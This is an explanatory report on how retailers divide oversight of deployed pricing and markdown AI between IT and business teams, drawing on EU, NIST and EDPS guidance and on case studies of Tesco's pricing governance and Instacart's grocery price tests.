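# Who oversees AI in retail after deployment: governance teams and shared accountability between IT and business units

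## What overseeing a retail AI system involves

Retailers use artificial intelligence (AI) to set prices, order stock, schedule staff, watch for theft and answer customers. Overseeing such a system after deployment means monitoring what it does, correcting it or switching it off when it goes wrong, and answering for the result. In a large retail firm, IT and the business units share this work. IT, which here covers the technology, data and engineering functions, builds or buys the system and keeps it running. The business units, such as pricing, merchandising, store operations and security, use its output to run the business. Each group sees part of what can go wrong, and firms divide the work between them in several ways.

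### A markdown model after launch

Suppose a supermarket has 20 packs of chicken, normally £4 each, that reach their use-by date tomorrow. Staff can cut the price to sell them, but it is hard to know by how much. A markdown model predicts how many packs will sell at each possible price, then picks the price that best serves a goal. If it predicts 9 sales at £3, 16 at £2 and 20 at £1, revenue would be £27, £32 or £20, and the store would throw away 11 packs, 4 packs or none. The model picks £2 if the goal is to maximise revenue and £1 if the goal is to minimise waste. A person has to choose the goal, because sales data can't determine which one is right.

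Predicting sales at a new price is uncertain because a shop has sales records only for the prices it has charged. Hua, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Markdowns in E-Commerce Fresh Retail*, describe a markdown system they built for Freshippo, Alibaba's fresh-food business. Fresh products have a short life and the seller gets few chances to change the price, so the model has little data for estimating sales at an untried price. They report that conventional machine learning forecast well but did not properly capture how sales respond to price. They therefore combined a machine-learning forecast with an economic model of demand, and calculated a series of prices for the product's remaining life.

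After launch, a heatwave, a rival's promotion or a school holiday changes what people buy, but the model keeps applying patterns from older data. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy "drift". Data feeds also break. If a delivery isn't recorded, the model may set a price as if 6 packs were on the shelf when there are 20. Some suppliers check for problems with the data. Afresh, which sells a fresh-food ordering tool to grocers, scores the quality of incoming data every day, and when the score is low, the tool prompts a store worker to enter the right order by hand, according to a company article from Dell.

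Staff also adapt to the tool, not always as its designers intended. A worker on a busy evening may put the £2 label on two hours late. The records then show poor sales at £2 during hours when shoppers saw £4, and the next version of the model is trained on those records. Other changes in routine are built into the product. According to Retail Technology's *East of England Co-op cuts waste with AI* (2025), the East of England Co-op, a British retailer, uses Retail Insight software that finds items near expiry and alerts staff only to those that need action, which spares them slow manual checks. However, an item that the software misses may now get no check at all.

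Oversight also has to account for scale. In a hypothetical chain of 400 stores, a model sets 300 markdowns per store each day, and 1% of them are badly wrong. Each store manager sees about three bad prices a day and dismisses them as minor, but the chain has 1,200 a day, or about 438,000 a year. If the errors fall at random, they may cost little. If most of them fall on one product, or on stores in one kind of neighbourhood, the firm has a problem that managers can't detect from a single store and that doesn't show up in the average error rate.

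### Deployers, overseers and overrides

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the two parties usually involved, the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. A grocer that buys a markdown tool is a deployer, while one that builds the tool and runs it under its own name is both. The Act attaches different duties to each role.

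Human oversight means people monitoring a system in use, with the knowledge and power to correct, override or stop it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a similar definition. It also warns that having a person monitor a system does not by itself improve the outcome. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from work by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give the operator a means to intervene. The operator must have the information needed to judge the output, be free in practice to overrule it, and have intentions that fit the role. A store worker with an override button has the means to intervene, but if her manager scolds her for every override, she is not free in practice to use it, even if her job description says she can.

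An override is a person's decision to replace the system's recommendation with their own choice, as when the worker prices the chicken at £1.50 instead of £2. It changes one recommendation and leaves the system running, so a firm also needs somebody who can stop the system.

Staff who have formal power to override an AI system often don't use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers could change the result. The EDPS reports that heavy workloads, inadequate training and unclear guidance held them back, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above. A second obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The same publication describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms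 with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, regardless of their experience. Neither case comes from retail, but a price label gets far less attention than a mammogram, so retail staff may be at least as likely to miss an AI system's errors.

No team can check 120,000 markdowns one by one before the shops open. Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that a human monitor cannot verify in real time whether a computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. For a markdown model, that means looking at totals, samples and unusual cases. This is a different job from printing the labels. In *Govern*, part of a voluntary playbook on AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises firms to separate a system's overseers from its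 users when assigning roles.

In this report, the responsible person does a task, and the accountable person answers for its result. For example, a data scientist may be responsible for retraining the markdown model, while the head of fresh food is accountable for how the new version affects sales and waste.

### The five oversight tasks

Official guidance divides the work finely, into dozens of recommended practices. Most of them fall under five tasks.

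1. Setting the goal and limits. Somebody decides how much revenue the firm will give up to avoid waste, how low a price may go and which products the model may not touch.

2. Approving use. Somebody decides that the system is good enough to run, and where. Later checks cannot rescue a bad decision here: the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of data protection authorities, warns that human oversight is no adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a constant need for human correction as a sign that the system should not be in production.

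3. Monitoring results. Somebody compares what the model predicted with what happened, and reads the overrides for patterns. The EDPS checklist includes a record of every override, regular samples of the decision log (10% is its example) and periodic reports to management.

4. Stopping or correcting. This runs from changing one price to shutting the model down in every store. The checklist calls the larger power "stop-the-line" authority, and adds that operators must be able to use it without fear of reprisal.

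5. Answering to the people affected. Shoppers, and sometimes employees, need a way to complain, a person who can put the error right, and a route by which the complaint reaches those who run the system. A wrong chicken price needs a refund. A wrong accusation of theft needs a good deal more.

Each of the cases that follow raises the same question: who did each of these five things, and which of them did nobody do?

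### Where oversight sits in the firm

A retailer can assign the tasks to several parts of its organisation, and the arrangements often overlap. If IT owns the system, the engineers who run the model also monitor it and decide when to intervene. They can fix a broken stock feed within the hour, but they may have no view on whether selling chicken for £1 is good business. If the business unit owns it, the head of fresh food makes the decisions and IT acts as a supplier. The head of fresh food knows the trade, but may also have a bonus that depends on the margin.

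The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on AI recommendations in recruitment and lending. According to the EDPS's summary, participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If the same holds in a pricing department, its staff will catch prices that lose money more reliably than prices that are profitable but unfair.

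A central governance team is a standing group that sets rules for AI systems across the firm and checks that departments follow them. The National Retail Federation, the American retail trade association, recommends such a team in its *Principles for the Use of AI in the Retail Sector* (NRF, 2023). It wants legal, compliance, marketing, communications and other business staff to work alongside the data scientists, with duties that run from testing to monitoring after deployment. The principles do not specify who in the group may switch a system off. In a joint team, which is closer to the daily work, IT and business-unit heads share the decisions about one or a few systems.

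The last two forms place oversight higher in the firm. A single executive owner is accountable for the firm's AI systems and has the budget and authority to act. A board committee reviews the risks less closely, and would hear about an individual problem only if it became a scandal. NIST describes both, and also suggests keeping the people who test a system separate from those who develop it, so that nobody has to evaluate their own work. Some industries extend this into three "lines of defense", with separate teams for development, risk management and audit, though NIST acknowledges that smaller organisations may find the full arrangement impractical.

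### Responsibility charts and the missing owner

Managers often record the division of duties in a responsibility chart, or RACI chart, named after the four letters used in its cells. *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, puts job titles across the top and tasks down the side. R marks the responsible person, who does the work, and A marks the accountable person, who ultimately answers for it. C marks the people they must consult beforehand, and I marks the people they must inform once the decision or the work is done. Each task can have many Cs and Is, and occasionally a second R, but only one A. For the task "stop the markdown model", an on-call engineer might be responsible, the head of fresh food accountable, the software supplier consulted and the store managers informed.

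The rule of a single A, or accountable person, matters most when something breaks. *How to Do RACI Charting and Analysis* (2017), a guide from the University of Connecticut, points out that two accountable people may each believe they have the final say. Each may also assume the other is handling the problem, which is more dangerous because no open dispute draws attention to it. Suppose the stock feed fails on a Friday evening and the model cuts the price of all chilled meat by 75%. The head of IT sees the feed error but considers prices the food department's responsibility. The head of fresh food sees the margin collapse and assumes IT is already repairing the fault. Both are accountable on paper, but each has a reasonable excuse for not acting, and the prices stay wrong until Monday. The effect is the same as a row with no A, where, as charting advice from the Association of American Medical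 Colleges (AAMC) notes, nobody faces a personal consequence when the job isn't done.

This rule comes from project management practice, not experiments, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Two departments can still discuss every decision together, as long as each task has one accountable person. For example, someone in fresh food could be accountable for the goal and someone in IT for the data feed. *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, by Smith and Erwin, describes a cross-functional exercise in which managers openly discuss and resolve their differences about who does what. For disputes that remain, the EDPS checklist adds a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. Without either of these, "shared accountability" does not solve the Friday evening problem.

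### Why the split is hard in retail

The chart is hard to fill in because the people who could spot a fault each see only part of it. IT sees logs and model error, the department sees customers and margin, and store staff see individual mistakes, such as a full-price label on chicken that expires tonight. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a risk framework that NIST is now revising, notes that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life often lack full visibility or control over the others. In the markdown example, the model's average error could stay steady all month while its mistakes shifted from salad to meat. IT's dashboard would show nothing unusual. The department would see falling margin on meat and might blame the weather. Store staff would see the mistakes but have nobody to report them to.

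Often a fourth party, the vendor, holds the model itself. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, automates markdown prices with a system from the software company Blue Yonder. Blue Yonder (2021) says it supplies proprietary AI through a cloud service that estimates how demand for each item in each store responds to price, and that the grocer's category strategy and pricing rules govern the result. The retailer therefore sets the goal and limits, while the vendor owns the model that turns them into prices. If the estimates go wrong, Morrisons depends largely on what the vendor shows it to find out why quickly.

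Vendor contracts are part of overseeing a retail AI system. NRF advises retailers to consider writing expectations about AI governance into these contracts and to "strongly encourage" suppliers to be open about their data sets and algorithms. That wording gives a small grocer little to bargain with. The Global Privacy Assembly goes further and says an overseer needs access to all the information relevant to the decision.

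A retailer that stops a vendor's model also needs another way to make the decisions the model was making. NIST's guidance includes contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems, and the EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of how well operators decide without the system. If a grocer switches off its markdown tool at six in the evening, someone in each store has to know how to price the chicken that is left to sell before closing.

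## Tesco and the claim of a joint pricing team

One named example of a joint team comes from Tesco, the largest British supermarket chain. In *Navigating the AI maze in retail beyond the black box*, an article for the trade body International Association of Department Stores (IADS), Sankoh (2024) advises retailers to appoint dedicated teams to oversee their AI systems, then points to Tesco. According to the article, in a pilot of AI-driven dynamic pricing, "IT teams and department heads collaborated closely" to introduce AI without compromising existing business processes. Dynamic pricing means changing prices often in response to demand, stock, time or competitors.

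That sentence is the whole account of the pilot, and it gives no dates, stores, products, measurements or results. It has no footnote, and the nearest one belongs to the previous sentence, which recommends governance teams in general. The article doesn't explain how IADS, whose field is department stores, learned about a trial at a grocer.

Even if the sentence is accurate, it does not describe full joint oversight. Teams fit a new tool into existing processes mostly before and during its launch. That work might have included two of the five oversight tasks, setting limits and approving use. The sentence leaves out who monitored the prices afterwards, who could stop the system and who dealt with complaints.

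Sankoh nonetheless calls such coordination critical for keeping AI decisions in line with operational goals and ethical considerations. To test this claim about results, a reader would need to know which prices the system recommended, how often people changed them, and how sales, waste and complaints compared with similar stores outside the pilot.

### JCPenney and Marks & Spencer

The same article says, just as briefly, that Marks & Spencer, a British food and clothing retailer, continually assesses its AI systems against customer expectations and ethical standards. Again it gives no footnote, and it doesn't say who carries out the assessments, how often, or whether one has ever led the company to change or withdraw a system.

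A month earlier, *AI in retail* (Sankoh, 2024) had recommended committees drawn from several departments to oversee AI. The article doesn't mention Tesco. Its example is JCPenney, an American department store chain, which gets one sentence without a footnote. In it, Sankoh writes that coordination across functions is necessary to keep AI projects aligned and to prevent departments from working in isolation. Sankoh doesn't say whether JCPenney has such a committee, who sits on it or what it decides.

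Examples this short can mislead even when they are true. The October article praises Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, for using AI in its supply chain in a way that fits its environmental values. It later reports a class action alleging that Patagonia used software from Talkdesk to intercept, record and analyse customers' communications without their consent. Even if the supply chain work was good practice, readers could not infer from it how another department was using a vendor's tool.

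### What Tesco told Parliament

Seven months after the IADS article on Tesco, Dominic Morrey, the company's commercial director for fresh food, answered questions about AI and pricing at a public House of Commons committee hearing. He appeared on 24 June 2025 with a legal director from Sainsbury's, a rival chain. The transcript is the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

Joshua Reynolds, a member of the committee, asked whether the two supermarkets used AI to set reductions, the yellow-sticker discounts on food close to its use-by date. Morrey said that Tesco did not. Store managers decide based on what they think will not sell in time, so one store may cut the price of a product that another leaves alone. This is the same decision as in the earlier £2 chicken example, but the manager makes it herself instead of only being able to override a markdown system. Field studies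 discussed later test whether people who can override an algorithm improve on it.

Reynolds then asked about electronic shelf labels, small screens that replace paper price tickets. Morrey described "a very limited trial". He said Tesco was looking at the labels to save labour, because it stocks more than 45,000 products and changing prices by hand takes a lot of work. He confirmed that the labels allow almost immediate price changes.

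Electronic labels would remove a practical barrier to dynamic pricing. They would also remove an unintended check, because an employee who replaces a paper ticket sees the new price and may notice that it is absurd. A price on a screen may change without any employee seeing it. But a firm that discovers a bad price can correct it on screens in every store within minutes, if someone has the authority to order the change.

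Reynolds then asked whether the supermarkets might use the labels for surge pricing, which raises prices when demand is high. He cited French supermarkets that raise the price of a barbecue when the sun comes out. Morrey replied that Tesco did not do this, had no plans to, and would not consider it, because customers would quickly shop elsewhere.

Reynolds pointed out that a price cut on expiring food is also dynamic pricing. Morrey first called it the opposite of dynamic pricing, then accepted that Tesco does "dynamically reduce prices" to prevent waste. The Sainsbury's witness denied any dynamic pricing, then also agreed that reductions count.

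### Whether the two accounts conflict

Morrey's evidence does not disprove the IADS claim. A pilot could have run and ended before June 2025. He spoke about current practice, and the committee did not ask him about earlier trials. The question about AI was also limited to reductions, and he answered "No, not our reduction pricing." Nobody asked whether AI helps set ordinary shelf prices, promotions or the offers in Clubcard, Tesco's loyalty scheme.

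The pilot may have taken place within Clubcard. In its April 2025 results, Tesco (2025) mentioned a trial of "Your Clubcard Prices" as part of an increasingly personalised offer. By its next annual report, Tesco (2026) had launched the scheme and was sending personalised coupons to more than 7 million customers every two weeks. Sankoh might have loosely described a trial of individual discounts as dynamic pricing, but this is a guess, since Sankoh gives no detail that would identify the scheme.

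Morrey's testimony is a better guide than the IADS sentence to how Tesco priced fresh food in mid-2025. He had a reason to play down dynamic pricing in front of politicians who were investigating it. But he was a named executive speaking on the record about his own department, and he gave specific answers that a former employee or a journalist could contradict, whereas the IADS sentence contains no details that anyone could check. The pilot may have happened, but it can't be used as evidence that joint teams work.

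### The "AI-Price Flex" report

*Tesco 2025*, an article on the trade website International Supermarket News, gives a much bolder account. It says that Tesco introduced a system called "AI-Price Flex" across the country in January 2025. According to the article, the system was developed with Google Cloud and changes shelf prices every hour in response to competitors, weather and the number of shoppers. The article also reports a 40% cut in the labour cost of price matching and includes a supportive quotation attributed to Ken Murphy, Tesco's chief executive.

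If this were true, Tesco would have had a national dynamic pricing system five months before Morrey told Parliament about a very limited trial of digital labels. Hourly price changes are hardly possible with paper tickets on 45,000 products. The article also says that AI caps price increases at times of peak demand. This implies that prices rise with demand, which Morrey denied.

Other figures in the article don't match Tesco's either. It says the system supports a promise to match prices at Aldi, a discount chain, on 1,200 products, but Morrey gave the number as 650, and the annual report says more than 600. The article also claims that Tesco cut food waste from 8% in 2020 to 1%, a fall of 87.5%. Tesco reports that the share of food it wasted in 2025/26 was 24% lower than in 2016/17. The baselines differ, but both accounts could be true only if the share had both risen and fallen sharply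 since 2016/17. With this many discrepancies and no confirmation from Tesco, the report of AI-Price Flex is not reliable evidence of how the company sets prices.

### What an independent pricing team can check

Morrey told the committee, "At Tesco, our pricing team is independent of our category team." In a supermarket, a category team manages a group of products, such as toiletries or dairy. It typically chooses the range and negotiates with suppliers, and the company judges it largely on sales and profit. Morrey didn't explain who the pricing team reports to or whether it can overrule a category manager.

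This arrangement is compatible with a joint team of the kind IADS describes. Such a team connects IT with the business, so a pricing team could work with engineers every day while remaining independent of the category team, which is another commercial department.

The case for separation is that a category manager has a stake in the price. A toiletries manager, for example, might want to charge £4.50 for women's razors and £4 for an equivalent men's pack because the sales data suggest that women will pay it. A pricing team that doesn't depend on the toiletries margin could compare the two packs, find no difference in cost and refuse. Tesco says that its own-brand razors for men and women cost the same, and that its teams monitor such products for price gaps. The teams also compare prices across the whole range with competitors' every day.

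This kind of check works when the rule is clear and the price is visible. The team can see whether a product matches Aldi's price, whether two equivalent items cost the same, and whether a store is charging the price on the central list. Checking is harder when the rule is in question. Charlie Maynard, another member of the committee, raised data showing large price gaps between toiletries for women and for men. Morrey answered that Tesco has no gaps on "like-for-like" products. That may be so, but somebody has to decide which products are alike. If the firm treats a different scent or a smaller production run as a real difference, two similar products can pass every check despite a gap in price.

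Tesco keeps separate price lists for its large stores, its online grocery service and its small Express shops, and Express prices are generally higher. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told the hearing that he had bought the same box of Weetabix for £2.20 in a poorer part of Birmingham and for £2 in a more prosperous one. He also compared a standard basket and found that it cost 11% more at the Express store than at the larger one. Morrey explained that small shops cost more to supply and run, and that the premium depends on the type of store, not the wealth of the area. Tesco had also equalised the prices of staples such as milk and replaced more than 200 branded items in Express stores with cheaper own-brand ones.

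Byrne then asked what percentage of the small stores are in the poorest neighbourhoods. Morrey said it depended on the definition and gave no figure. The Sainsbury's witness had no data to hand and offered to write to the committee. A pricing team could confirm that every Express shop charges the correct Express price, find no errors, and still not know who pays the premium. This can happen without AI, but an AI system would make it harder to detect because there might be no published list to compare the prices with. Personalised offers make it harder still, since two customers at the same shelf may pay different amounts and neither can see what the other was offered. The price tests on the delivery platform Instacart, discussed in the next section, raise the same problem.

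Some faults come to light only when someone outside the firm complains. Tesco used to leave unit prices, such as the price per 100 grams, off its Clubcard offers. Reynolds said that Which?, a British consumer organisation, had shamed the company into adding them. Morrey said more mildly that Tesco had acted after others raised concerns. Tesco's daily price monitoring had not led it to put unit prices on the tickets. A check on competitiveness tests whether Tesco's price is low enough to keep a customer, not whether the customer can compare two packs.

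Once a model recommends prices, a pricing team also depends on IT. The team can notice that the price of salmon has doubled, but it needs IT to trace the cause to a broken stock feed. If the pricing team uses the model itself, it can't serve as an independent check on the model, even though it is independent of the category team. NIST's advice to separate users from overseers would then call for another reviewer.

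### The joint work that Tesco documents

Tesco has done other AI work jointly. In December 2025 it announced an AI lab with Mistral AI, a French developer, and in 2026 its staff tested an AI shopping assistant. Working with a supplier and letting employees look for faults can both improve a system, but neither determines who monitors it once customers depend on it, or who can switch it off.

Tesco's annual report for the year to February 2026 describes something closer to a governance team, an "AI strategy governance group" that is one of several committees supporting its top executives. The group defines and carries out the company's AI strategy and guides priorities by weighing risk against reward. It is also responsible for balancing the pursuit of AI opportunities with good practice and accepted principles for responsible use. It raises significant matters with the board or its audit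 committee "as appropriate".

The description omits details that matter for oversight. It doesn't name the group's chair or members, although Tesco does name the executive who chairs its sustainability committee. It gives no timetable for reporting, whereas the group's counterpart for general risk and compliance reports twice a year. It also doesn't mention any power to stop a particular system. The group is supposed to both advance the company's use of AI and keep it within bounds, and these aims can conflict because members who have promised savings from a project may hesitate to halt it.

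The AI group's place in Tesco's risk structure may matter more for pricing. Tesco lists 12 principal risks and the bodies that oversee each one. The AI group appears under technology, the risk that important systems fail, but not under customers and competition or regulatory compliance, which would probably cover the harm from an unfair price. Tesco says it has now considered the effects of AI across all its principal risks, so people responsible for pricing may well be discussing them. But the annual report's list of overseers doesn't show which body would bring the engineers and the pricing team together.

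Tesco's executive committee is a documented case of IT and business leaders sharing decisions, with authority over both departments. Its members include the chief technology officer, the chief executive of the UK business and the heads of other business units. It holds 11 scheduled meetings a year and informal ones every week. The committee handles strategy, budgets, major contracts and risk across a company with 3,724 stores. It could decide whether Tesco should use AI to price food at all, but it is too removed from daily pricing to notice when a model misprices a product such as salmon.

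Tesco also sorts AI uses by risk, separating those that could raise productivity at an acceptable level of risk from those that need stronger controls. It gives no examples of either, so it is unclear where a pricing model would fall. Outsiders may learn a little more in 2027, when a new provision of the UK's corporate governance code requires the board to declare whether the company's most important controls are effective. Tesco has identified those controls internally. If any of them governs an AI system, the board's declaration will have to cover that control.

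## Instacart and the price tests run with grocers

Instacart is an American platform where people order groceries from local stores for delivery or pickup. From 2023, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*, it let retailers test prices on its shoppers. Two people could see different prices for the same item at the same store at the same time. Instacart stopped the tests in December 2025, less than two weeks after investigators published evidence of them. Instacart owned the software while the grocers set most of the prices, unlike at Tesco, where the team that checks prices works for the company that charges them. Far more is public about Instacart than about the grocers.

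### How a price test worked

The software came from Eversight, a company Instacart bought in 2022. Like a markdown model, it requires data on how sales respond to untried prices. It collects that data by showing new prices to some shoppers and recording what they buy.

Suppose a grocer runs an A/B test on a box of cereal that sells for $4.00. The software shows that price to 1,000 shoppers and $4.40 to another 1,000. In the first group 100 people buy the cereal, and in the second 92 do. A 10% higher price has cut sales by 8%, so the elasticity, the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in price, is −0.8. Revenue rises only slightly, from $400 to about $405, but if each box costs the grocer $3, gross profit rises from $100 to about $129. Because shoppers are assigned to prices at random, the grocer can attribute the difference in sales to the price, apart from random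 noise.

The grocer set the limits for the price tests. According to Instacart's product page *Empowering world class brands and retailers*, prices move up and down in "controlled ranges" within the retailer's existing pricing rules, depending on its goals for the category. The software then designs, launches and evaluates the experiments automatically. Eversight adds that it automates routine actions and sends exceptions and high-impact decisions to the merchant, the manager who runs a category of products. It also flags broken rules and recommends which ones should take priority. A new client starts with a few categories, expands to all of them, and can later relax the constraints at the merchant's discretion.

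According to this description, a grocer approved the rules and categories, but at least some tests went live without anyone there looking at the individual prices. Eversight does not explain what makes a decision high-impact or who sets that threshold. The description comes from sales pages, so a particular grocer may have kept tighter control than it suggests.

Shoppers in Instacart's price tests saw an ordinary price. On its product page, Instacart assures retailers that end shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and calls the price changes negligible.

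### What the investigators found

Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, investigated the tests with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news outlet. Groundwork's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five sessions in September 2025, covering three Safeway and two Target stores in Seattle; Washington, D.C.; Saint Paul, Minnesota; and North Canton, Ohio. In four sessions, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time. In the fifth, they sat together in a conference room. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and bought nothing. They chose store pickup or entered the store's address so that delivery distance would not affect the comparison.

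About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at a Washington Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Among items with several prices, the gap between the lowest and highest averaged 13% and was as high as 23%. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. At the Seattle Safeway, the same groceries came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. In November, 88 more volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers, and the researchers found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

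The researchers analysed submissions from 193 shoppers, fewer than 40 per store on average, after removing incomplete and incorrect ones. News reports usually mention 437 shoppers, the number before those removals. The volunteers came mainly from the two organisations' members and followers and did not represent the American population. The basic finding still holds, because two simultaneous screenshots are enough to prove that two prices existed, but nobody can use the 74% to estimate how much of Instacart's whole catalogue was under test.

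The most quoted figure, $1,200 a year for a household of four, is the weakest. The researchers took 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries. This assumes that one family pays the highest price for the basket all year while another always pays the lowest. Instacart objected that the tests were short and random and that the basket was atypical. It is right on the first point, because a family that pays a high price one month and a low one the next loses little.

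Within a single shopping trip, however, the price differences did not reliably cancel out. Nearly all the shoppers at the Saint Paul Target fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If the software had set each item's price separately, shoppers would have seen many more combinations of prices. The basket cost $86.78 for the most expensive group and $81.24 for the cheapest.

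The researchers also found tests that varied the crossed-out "original" price shown beside the current one. Everyone at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup at $4.99, but the original price was $5.29 for some shoppers and as much as $5.59 for others, which made the discount look larger. A pricing rule that limits only what shoppers pay would not prevent this.

### Random variation or personal data

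The volunteers reported their age, race, gender and income, and those in the Target sessions also reported how often they used Instacart. The researchers compared average prices between groups and ran regressions that accounted for several characteristics at once. The differences were small and not statistically significant. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned customers at random, by product category and store location.

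The investigators found no link between prices and shoppers' profiles or personal data, but some journalists reported one. Kundu (2025), in *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI*, wrote that prices varied with the customer's profile, and Common Dreams' *Maryland Becomes First US State to Ban Surveillance Pricing for Groceries* attributed the higher prices to shoppers' personal data.

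The investigators could not rule out a link between shoppers' characteristics and the prices they saw, because the sample was too small to detect a modest effect and the survey left out details such as the shopper's device. Instacart had also given reason for suspicion when it bought Eversight, by promoting the chance to test "customized pricing and promotions" with "individual customers". *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation to a United Nations working group, notes that the two companies' patents mention purchase history, household size and income. Instacart told the investigators that the patents used overly broad language to keep its options open. Companies often draft patents broadly for that reason, and a patent doesn't prove that anyone used the method. The evidence points to random variation in item prices, but Instacart acknowledged that food brands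 advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to target discounts.

### What the companies replied

In a reply that Groundwork Collaborative published alongside the findings, Instacart said that "Retail partners set and control their prices on Instacart", that only 10 of them ran tests, and that all 10 already charged more on the platform than in their stores. It added that most customers saw the standard price. Gardner and Gedye counter that 92% of the Seattle shoppers saw a basket total above the lowest one. Both statements can be true if the standard price was not the lowest. The investigators didn't know the prices before the tests, so they could not say how many people were shown an increase.

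The claim about retailers' control was wrong for two of the five stores. Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart, did not share pricing information with it and did not dictate the prices it showed. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs and had been testing how large that charge should be. It said the tests had ended.

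Costco, Kroger and Albertsons, which owns Safeway, did not respond to the researchers' questions about the tests, and Sprouts declined to comment. None of them confirmed approving a test, and only Target denied a part in setting the prices. Instacart's published statements do not name the 10 partners.

### The end of the tests

On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced an immediate end to all item price tests on its platform. Retailers may still charge different prices at different stores. In a pricing guide published in 2026, Instacart promises that customers who shop at the same store at the same time will see the same item prices, and that it will never use personal information to set them.

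Personal discounts and tests of promotions continue, and Instacart told Consumer Reports that such tests are standard industry practice, according to the publication's *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. One neighbour may therefore pay $5 for cereal while another, with a targeted coupon, pays $4. Instacart argues that personal data only lowers the price in such cases. That is true relative to the listed price, but a retailer that expects to hand out many coupons can set a higher listed price.

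It is less clear what happened in physical stores. Instacart's product page offers Eversight tests there too, with paper tickets or electronic labels. Gardner and Gedye asked whether the company used its own electronic labels, Carrot Tags, for price testing, and it replied that the two were "not currently integrated".

### Inquiries and new laws

In December 2025, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had sent Instacart a formal demand for information about Eversight. The FTC called the press reports disturbing but would not confirm an investigation. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC that month concerned delivery charges, refunds and subscriptions, not price tests.

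New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to Instacart in January 2026. Since November 2025, state law has required most companies that use personal data to set prices to disclose it prominently. James complains in *Attorney General James Demands Answers from Instacart about Algorithmic Pricing* (New York Attorney General) that Instacart put its disclosure on a page shoppers could reach only by clicking on fine print. The wording was also confusing. Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026) quotes the required statement that an algorithm set the price using personal data, followed by Instacart's note that some prices varied through randomised tests. In March, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Instacart for documents about its pricing policies. No findings from these inquiries appear to be public as of October 2026.

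Maryland's ban on using personal data to raise an individual's grocery prices took effect on 1 October 2026. The law also requires shelf prices to stay fixed for a full business day. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and companies get 45 days to correct a violation before a fine applies. Consumer Reports criticises the law for exempting loyalty schemes and setting no baseline price, without which a retailer can present every price as a discount.

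New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act, which takes effect in August 2027, is stricter. Shoppers will be able to sue, including in class actions, and the Act appears to cover both grocers and delivery platforms, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing* (2026). It applies even to prices that an algorithm only recommends based on personal data, so a merchant's approval would not make such a price lawful. Connecticut also has a ban, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *New Jersey bans grocery stores from setting prices using shopper's personal data*. New York City's council has approved one, according to Berthiaume's *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (2026).

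All of these laws focus on personal data. A random test of the kind Instacart describes doesn't use personal data to set prices, so most of their provisions would not apply to it. Maryland's one-day rule restricts how often a shelf price changes, but it may not stop a platform from showing two shoppers different prices if each price stays fixed. Instacart ended the tests under public pressure, before any of the bans took effect.

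The laws give grocers a reason to learn what their vendors' software does. A pricing manager can see the recommended price but may not know which data produced it. To find out, she needs the vendor's cooperation and probably her own IT department's help.

### Who held the five oversight tasks

At the 10 partners, the pricing or merchant team set the goal and limits, and the software recommended which rules to put first. On the Target storefront, Instacart chose the goal, which was to cover its own costs. Target's staff were not involved, although shoppers saw Target's name above the prices.

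It is harder to tell who approved the tests. Instacart decided to offer them, and each partner presumably signed a contract and chose the categories. The software then launched individual tests and referred only some decisions to a person. None of the companies has named anyone at a grocer who approved a test, or said whether legal or IT staff reviewed it first.

Eversight's reports let a pricing team monitor whether a new price raised sales or margin. To judge whether the prices were fair, someone also had to compare what different shoppers would pay for a whole basket, which Instacart had the data to do. Neither Instacart nor the grocers have published such a comparison, if they made one. The public learned how the totals compared through screenshots collected by volunteers.

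Instacart showed in December that it could stop every test at once. Target could object to the tests but not stop them. The contracts that determine whether a partner could halt a running test within the hour, or had to ask Instacart to do it, are not public.

Answering to shoppers was the weakest of the five. Shoppers had no reason to complain about tests they didn't know about. Once they found out, Instacart responded publicly but insisted that retailers controlled the prices, and the retailers said almost nothing. This is the Friday evening problem from the markdown example, but between two companies instead of two departments. Instacart admitted that it had fallen short of some customers' expectations, but its announcement did not mention refunds.

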